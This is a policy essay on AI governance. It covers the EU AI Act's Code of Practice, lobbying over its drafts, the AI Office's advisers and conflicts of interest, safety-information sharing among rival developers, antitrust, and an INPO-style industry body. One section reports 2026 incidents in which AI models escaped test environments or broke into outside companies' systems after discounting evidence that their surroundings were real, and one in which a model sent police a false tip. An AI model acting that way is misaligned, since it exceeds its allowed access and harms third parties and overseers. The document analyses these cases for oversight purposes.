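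Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must therefore test for loss of control, which gets one sentence in Adra's research agenda. The chapter also specifies several things the agenda leaves open, such as which capabilities to examine and what happens after a bad result.

The Code's weakest point is that each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. If two companies' models got the same result on a test for cyberattack skills, one company could release its model and the other could hold its model back, and both would comply with the Code. The AI Office can object, but it needs enough expertise to argue that a company has set the wrong level. The public will find it even harder to challenge a company's decision, because developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is needed to deal with systemic risk.

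#### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic has also signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

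Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and may have to answer more questions. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they keep to the Code. This is the main reason to sign, and no ordinary platform can offer it. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but the Act still applies to it.

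However, the Code adds no duties of its own. The Digital Omnibus notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories comply. Before the amendment, the Commission could have given the Code general validity across the EU, including for Meta. Now the Commission can only assess whether the Code is adequate and publish the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate.

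A member of the European Parliament complained of discrepancies between the Code and the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that the Ombudsman took the matter up with the Commission. One disputed point is how developers report energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. If a code requires less than the law and the regulator mainly checks compliance with the code, the law's other requirements may go unenforced.

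### Did the developers weaken it?

In April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken it. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with participants and on confidential lobby papers.

The best-supported part of the charge is about access. Of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved, only the model developers could attend the separate workshops. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Everyone else took part in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on each other's. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Participants said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society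 got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim seems to conflict with the Commission's call for participants, which promised developers a channel that others did not have. The Commission gave a better defence at the time, that the people who have to follow a rule should be able to discuss it with those who write it.

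Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but voting for a question in a meeting of several hundred people gives a participant much less influence than spending an afternoon with the chairs.

#### Two passages from draft to final text

Whether the access changed the text is a separate matter, and two passages help to answer it.

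The second draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to address. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. The final Code does not include it among the four named risks. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they decide whether any of these count as systemic.

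**Copyright.** The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets a developer obtains from others. The third draft replaced this with a reasonable effort to obtain adequate information. The final chapter has five measures (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), none of which covers such datasets.

Both changes went in the direction the companies wanted, which is good evidence of influence but doesn't prove that the workshops caused the changes. The companies also lobbied governments, the US administration wrote to the Commission opposing the Code, and the chairs may have accepted the legal argument that a code cannot demand more than the Act. European companies were pushing in the same direction, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that their general message was that the Act and the Code go too far.

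The same pressure did not remove the gravest risks of advanced AI from the list. The second draft already treated nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight as systemic, and both remain in the final list. A representative of a non-profit told the campaign groups that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but much less than the copyright rules. The copyright rules cost a developer money on every model, while several signatories were already testing their models for weapons and cyberattack risks under their own policies. The drafting therefore does not show what would happen to a safety rule as expensive as the copyright rules.

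The chairs could have settled much of the argument by publishing the minutes of every workshop and a reason for each substantial change between drafts. This would have taken some of their time and revealed few trade secrets.

### Who advises the regulator

Now that the Code is finished, several standing bodies connect outsiders to the AI Office. They differ most in the actions they can trigger.

| Body | Who sits in it | What it can trigger |
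|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts chosen by the Commission | A "qualified alert" about a model, after which the Commission may investigate |
| Advisory forum | Industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academics, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | Opinions and recommendations |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code and chose to join, with the AI Office in the chair | A shared reading of the Code |
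| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | An opinion on whether the Code is adequate, which the Commission must take into account |
| JTC 21 | Experts in the European standards organisations | Standards that bring a presumption of compliance for high-risk systems |

The scientific panel matters most for advanced AI. It can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model not classified as a systemic risk should be. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it would be embarrassed if it ignored a written warning from its own scientists and the model later did harm.

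The forum looks more like a technology platform because its membership is mixed and it lacks power. Unlike Adra's rules, however, the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests.

The taskforce contains only companies and their regulator. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*, most signatories have joined, and the taskforce is meant to get everyone to apply the Code in the same way. This is useful because a phrase like "adequately qualified" evaluators can be read in different ways until somebody defines it. But the taskforce's interpretations could also make a strict rule lenient without changing the text. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and members. It should also publish the interpretations and let the scientific panel comment on them before they take effect.

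#### When the standards come late

JTC 21, the committee whose closed papers led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, has affected the law more than any of the advisers because its standards were late. It began in 2021, but its standards for high-risk systems were not ready when companies needed them. This delay is one reason given in the Digital Omnibus for postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months. Another reason was that governments were slow. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision.

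The delay was a political choice, because the Act could have applied without standards and left companies to show compliance in their own way. But it shows the danger of letting a law depend on a committee that works by consensus. Companies that don't want the rule gain from every month a standard is late, so they don't need to defeat it. The thirteen chairs of the Code finished in under a year because they could write the text themselves after hearing from everyone. Founders of a platform that will draft safety methods for a regulator would do well to copy this, with independent editors, a fixed deadline, and a regulator that can use the latest draft if the editors miss the deadline.

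### From a platform's test to a regulator's order

A platform and a regulator each have what the other is short of. The platform has engineers, research projects and a place to compare methods, while the regulator can open a company's doors and punish a refusal. Take the earlier example of a test that detects when AI agents exceed their instructions, developed with a grant under the ADR Partnership. It could reach a reluctant developer in five steps:

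1. The research team publishes the method and a free tool. Companies and universities in the platform try it out and report where it gives wrong answers.
2. The AI Office's scientific adviser checks that the test measures what it is supposed to.
3. The Office demands access to a developer's model and has independent experts run the test.
4. If the model fails, the Office orders the developer to fix it, and can fine a developer that breaks its duties.
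5. At the next review of the Code, which the AI Office must hold at least every two years, the method becomes part of what signatories promise to do.

This works even if the developer is not a member of the platform, so it avoids the main weakness of voluntary arrangements, including agreements among rival developers.

The second step is the most likely to fail, because nobody is required to take it. The ADR memorandum counts projects that provide input to regulation, but a project can provide input even if no official reads its report. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing a yearly list of the tests it needs and cannot find. The platform would then add these tests to its research agenda or explain why it had not.

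Cooperation inside a platform can also make the test unreliable, because a developer that helps to design it can train its model to pass. The platform should therefore develop the method openly and leave the actual questions to the Office, which would keep them secret. The rule on switching off logs lets the Office reuse those questions.

When the Commission judges whether an outside expert is independent, it has to consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff and resources. A university laboratory that joins a developer in an EU-funded research project signs such a contract, and may then find it harder to be appointed to test that developer's model or a rival's. The rule is a good one, but a platform that brings every competent laboratory into joint projects with industry could leave the regulator with nobody to hire. Some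 laboratories should stay out of those projects, and the public funder should pay them enough to make this possible.

### Borrowed expertise

The AI Office needs knowledge held mostly by the companies it supervises. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. Those 72 people have to deal with every general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

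Because it was short of staff, the Commission hired a group of consultants led by the French firm Wavestone to help organise the work on the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft while it was supporting the AI Office. It also found that Accenture, a partner of several model developers, owned the second firm, and that the third, a think tank, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. According to participants, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising 1,600 responses gave the consultants some say in which of them the chairs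 noticed.

More staff would help, though the Office will probably never match the developers' salaries. It can partly make up for this by concentrating on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, argued for this before enforcement began and suggested cyber risks as one place to start. The Office can also use its access to models to study them directly. An official who has spent a month inside a developer's system with an employee's permissions depends much less on the developer's account of it.

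### Promotion and policing under one roof

The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that also promotes European AI. The Commission set up the Office in 2024 with units for innovation and for robotics alongside those for regulation and safety, and half of its current staff work outside the two enforcement teams. The Digital Omnibus also lets the Office support companies by running a regulatory sandbox, where they can develop and test new AI systems under supervision before the systems go on sale.

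Responsibilities are mixed in the same way at the top, where Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner to whom campaigners wrote about enforcing the Act, is also in charge of the gigafactories. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she promised in early 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The AI Office might find in 2029 that a model was unsafe when its developer was the largest customer of a gigafactory that was short of customers. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model would then hurt a project on which the same commissioner had staked billions of euros.

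Trade puts further pressure on the Commission. After it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so it has to weigh fining an American developer against the risk of tariffs on European cars.

Keeping the two roles together has advantages. Officials who fund AI research hear about new methods early, and a small agency that only does enforcement might have less influence in a dispute with a very large company. But the United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and in 1974 Congress split it in two.

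A full split in the EU would need new legislation. Without it, the Commission could still achieve a partial split by placing the two enforcement teams under a different commissioner from the one who oversees gigafactories and research funding. It could also promise to publish a reasoned answer to every qualified alert from the scientific panel within, say, 30 days. The Commission could still decide not to act against a developer, but it would have to explain why in public.

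## Sharing safety information between rival developers

A regulator can demand information about a model on its market, but it has to know what to ask for. The company that built the model is usually the first to notice a new danger, and its competitors are often the next who need to know. If one developer finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt may already work on other companies' models. A body made up of developers could pass on the warning within hours.

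### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the membership was the same in May 2026. It did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

The Frontier Model Forum is a US non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum does not lobby, and a board of representatives from the member companies oversees it. The board has no seats for researchers, governments or consumer groups, whereas Adra gives half its board seats to researchers.

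The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million in 2025, up from $2 million the year before. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund, paid for by its four founders and several philanthropic donors. The fund awarded a little over $9 million to 23 recipients in its first two rounds. One product is a 322-question test, also available to regulators and academics, that measures how well a model can solve practical problems in virus research.

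The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to provide evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that they support outside testing, and that their safety reviews may delay or stop a release. Applicants must also commit to three years of funding. These conditions are sensible for a group that wants to set an example, but they exclude developers with powerful models and careless safety practices, which are the companies members would most need to reach.

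#### The agreement of March 2025

The members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data
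- threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

A company that receives a warning may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as testing its own models or repairing a flaw. This protects the sender, because competitors who learn that a model has become very good at hacking also learn how far the sender's research has progressed.

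Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but does not report how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or how many led to a repair. Publishing those three numbers once a year would let outsiders judge whether the agreement works without revealing any secrets.

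The Forum has not published the agreement, so it is unclear what happens to a member that withholds a discovery. Since sharing is voluntary, the member probably faces no penalty. The Forum also has no known power to inspect a member's systems, delay a model's release or make a company publish a test result.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. The Forum's newest product may be more useful than most of them. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. It scores what an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can use the technique, and how easily others could discover it. Companies that rate flaws the same way can agree on which to repair first, but the scale doesn't require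 them to repair any. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026.

#### Sharing with rivals and reporting to the state

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued that sharing among companies and reporting to a public authority should stay separate. Companies share less if a warning to a competitor can trigger a legal duty or a fine.

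The concern is reasonable, but it also suits companies that would rather not report. If developers share every serious discovery only through a confidential channel, the authorities may never hear of it. American aviation combines confidential and mandatory reporting. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, but accidents must be reported to official investigators. An AI regulator could likewise leave near misses to the Forum and require developers to report actual break-ins to the regulator, whether or not they have already told their rivals.

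### The US government's consortium

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department launched a body with a much wider membership, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It had more than 200 members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, and the Forum was a founding member. The consortium was part of the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the government's standards agency. Its members signed research agreements and helped develop guidance on testing AI.

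This was closer to a European technology platform than the Forum is. It brought the developers together with their critics, and it could not make any developer hand over a model.

It also depended on one administration's interest in the subject. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. The centre has continued to consult industry, and in March 2026 the Forum answered its questions about the security of AI agents. The consortium's status is unclear. Founders who want a public body to outlast an election need to base it on legislation, since a government can change the purpose of a programme based on an executive order without asking its members.

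### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rival companies can agree to, even for a good cause. It lets them do some research together but forbids agreements that restrict competition without sufficient benefit. Sharing a test method leaves each company free to build and sell what it wants, while an agreement to delay products takes away something customers would otherwise have had.

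A European case involving carmakers warns technology platforms that technical cooperation between rivals can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Together with Daimler, they had used regular technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. They also agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required, although each was able to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

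The table applies the same reasoning to AI developers.

| What rivals do together | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak or a test method | Low | Each company still decides what to release and when |
| Agree on minimum tests before release | Moderate | The tests may protect the public, or keep smaller competitors out |
| Exchange release dates or training plans | High | A company that knows its rival will be late can afford to slow down |
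| Agree to delay new models | Highest | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy |

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes their case. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

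The plaintiffs object to what their lead lawyer calls "private self-serving agreements", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

To win, the subscribers must prove that there was an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything. However, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that three days after the essay, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures. The companies have a good defence if they discussed test methods, but may not if they discussed when to release their next models.

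#### A waiver, or just clearer guidance?

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right about different activities, since existing law leaves plenty of room to share jailbreaks but much less to coordinate a slowdown.

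The companies then apparently asked for more, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means protecting a company's position against newcomers. The suspicion has some basis, because today's leaders would gain if they could agree on a pace of development that suited them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

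The case for protecting narrower cooperation is stronger. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring joint work on security risks. Losing an American antitrust case can cost a company three times the damage it caused, so a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing information even when it is probably legal. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

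For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the regulators. The timing is good, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They last issued such guidelines in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

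Companies can also use existing procedures. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to cooperate than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, they can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, or register a joint research venture, which limits any later antitrust damages to the actual loss. In Europe, founders can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new kind of cooperation.

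Clear guidance and a lawyer in the meeting are probably enough for rival developers to share safety information. But the safest way to get a joint delay is for a government to order it, because companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the developers each disclosed in turn that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. These incidents gave them good reason to warn one another. The table also includes Anthropic's later report on actions outside cybersecurity tests.

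| Developer | What happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, an agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | A company blog post |
| Anthropic | Models broke into outside systems in four cases | The company's own disclosures, from 30 July to 9 September |
| Anthropic | A separate incident | UK government testers reported it |
| Meta | A model entered another company's system | Meta confirmed it in August |
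| Google | A model entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it by September |
| Anthropic | Models took unintended actions on real websites | The company's own report, on 9 October |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains its first four cases. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) cover the other two developers, Meta and Google.

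The October report covered a false tip about unsolved murders that a Claude model had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked the tip as spam. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but nothing public indicates that it played a part in any of these discoveries, though it may have passed on warnings in confidence. The incidents also do not clearly fall under its agreement, which covers flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities, whereas a test machine with an unintended internet connection is a fault in a company's procedures.

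A one-page alert after the first case could have prompted every member to check that its test machines were actually offline. It would have revealed no trade secrets and created almost no legal risk. It is unclear whether an alert would have prevented a later break-in, because the disclosure dates do not show when each incident took place. There is still a strong case for adding test failures to the agreement, and the Forum could do so without asking any government.

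The US government was also still building its own channel. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force assigned one of its members to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### What an evaluator saw inside Anthropic

Companies can only share what they have noticed and are willing to admit. An outsider with access to internal data can find things that a company has missed or played down. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed that independent experts review developers' confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as auditors do in many industries.

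METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did much the same at Anthropic in October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. An outsider testing only the published models could measure the speed-up, at least roughly, but would struggle to find its cause.

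METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. This is probably the most valuable result, because it corrected a company's account of itself. Five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had reached the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

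But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. This is plausible: if the evidence shows how a company uses AI to do research twice as fast, competitors could use it to do the same. The public therefore has METR's conclusion but cannot check how METR reached it, and the company under examination chose what to redact.

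The AI Office or a US agency could reduce this problem by reading the full text under a system of tiered disclosure and stating publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. This would take a few days' work and reveal nothing to competitors.

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. More developers have now promised to give outsiders access. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

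According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company hires its own auditor, it can also choose a lenient one. The accord would be stronger if the task force published a list of acceptable auditors and each company had to disclose what its auditor was not allowed to see.

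### The nuclear industry's institute

An industry body can have real power over its members, as the American nuclear industry showed after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there recognised the problem in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the incident.

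By the end of the year, the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its influence came from several sources at once:

- **Peer inspections.** Teams that included engineers from other utilities visited each plant, normally every couple of years, and watched people work.
- **Ratings.** INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learned at a private meeting how their plants compared with everybody else's.
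- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took the ratings into account in its premiums.
- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed the regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the plant for years while its owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning letter about its management. The criticism was much the same as before, but the closed plant was now costing the company money every day, and its top executives soon left.

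Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply over the next two decades, although new regulation and better equipment also helped. The system could still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time.

INPO also relied on secrecy to encourage frankness, so people living near a plant could not find out how its peers had graded it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's incident reports from the public because the institute had supplied them voluntarily.

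#### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One more accident could have ended the industry | Partly. A disaster could bring strict laws for everyone, but a rival's accident can also win a company customers |
| Inspection | Regular visits by peers | Not yet. The outside auditors are only now arriving |
| Ratings | One scale for all plants | No. The Forum has a scale for jailbreaks but none for companies |
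| Insurance | Cover depended on membership | No known equivalent |
| Regulator | Could close any plant | In the EU, yes, for models on its market. In the US, Congress is still debating bills |

Most nuclear utilities also had the advantage of hardly competing, because they sold electricity in their own regions. An engineer from Ohio could walk through a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would take away its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who visited Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI win Anthropic's customers. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors who work for no developer, along the lines of METR, and who cannot join one for some time after they leave.

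Insurance would also be harder to use in AI than in nuclear power, because federal rules require nuclear operators to carry it, whereas a very large AI company can choose to pay for its own losses. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. An insurer could impose inspections on a company of that size only if the law required the company to buy cover.

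The United States has no AI regulator, but it may get one before rival developers have a system for sharing safety information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three bills has passed.

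Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join that organisation, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies hope to launch theirs by early 2027, without government oversight. Unless a law later requires membership, a developer that dislikes an inspector's findings could leave.
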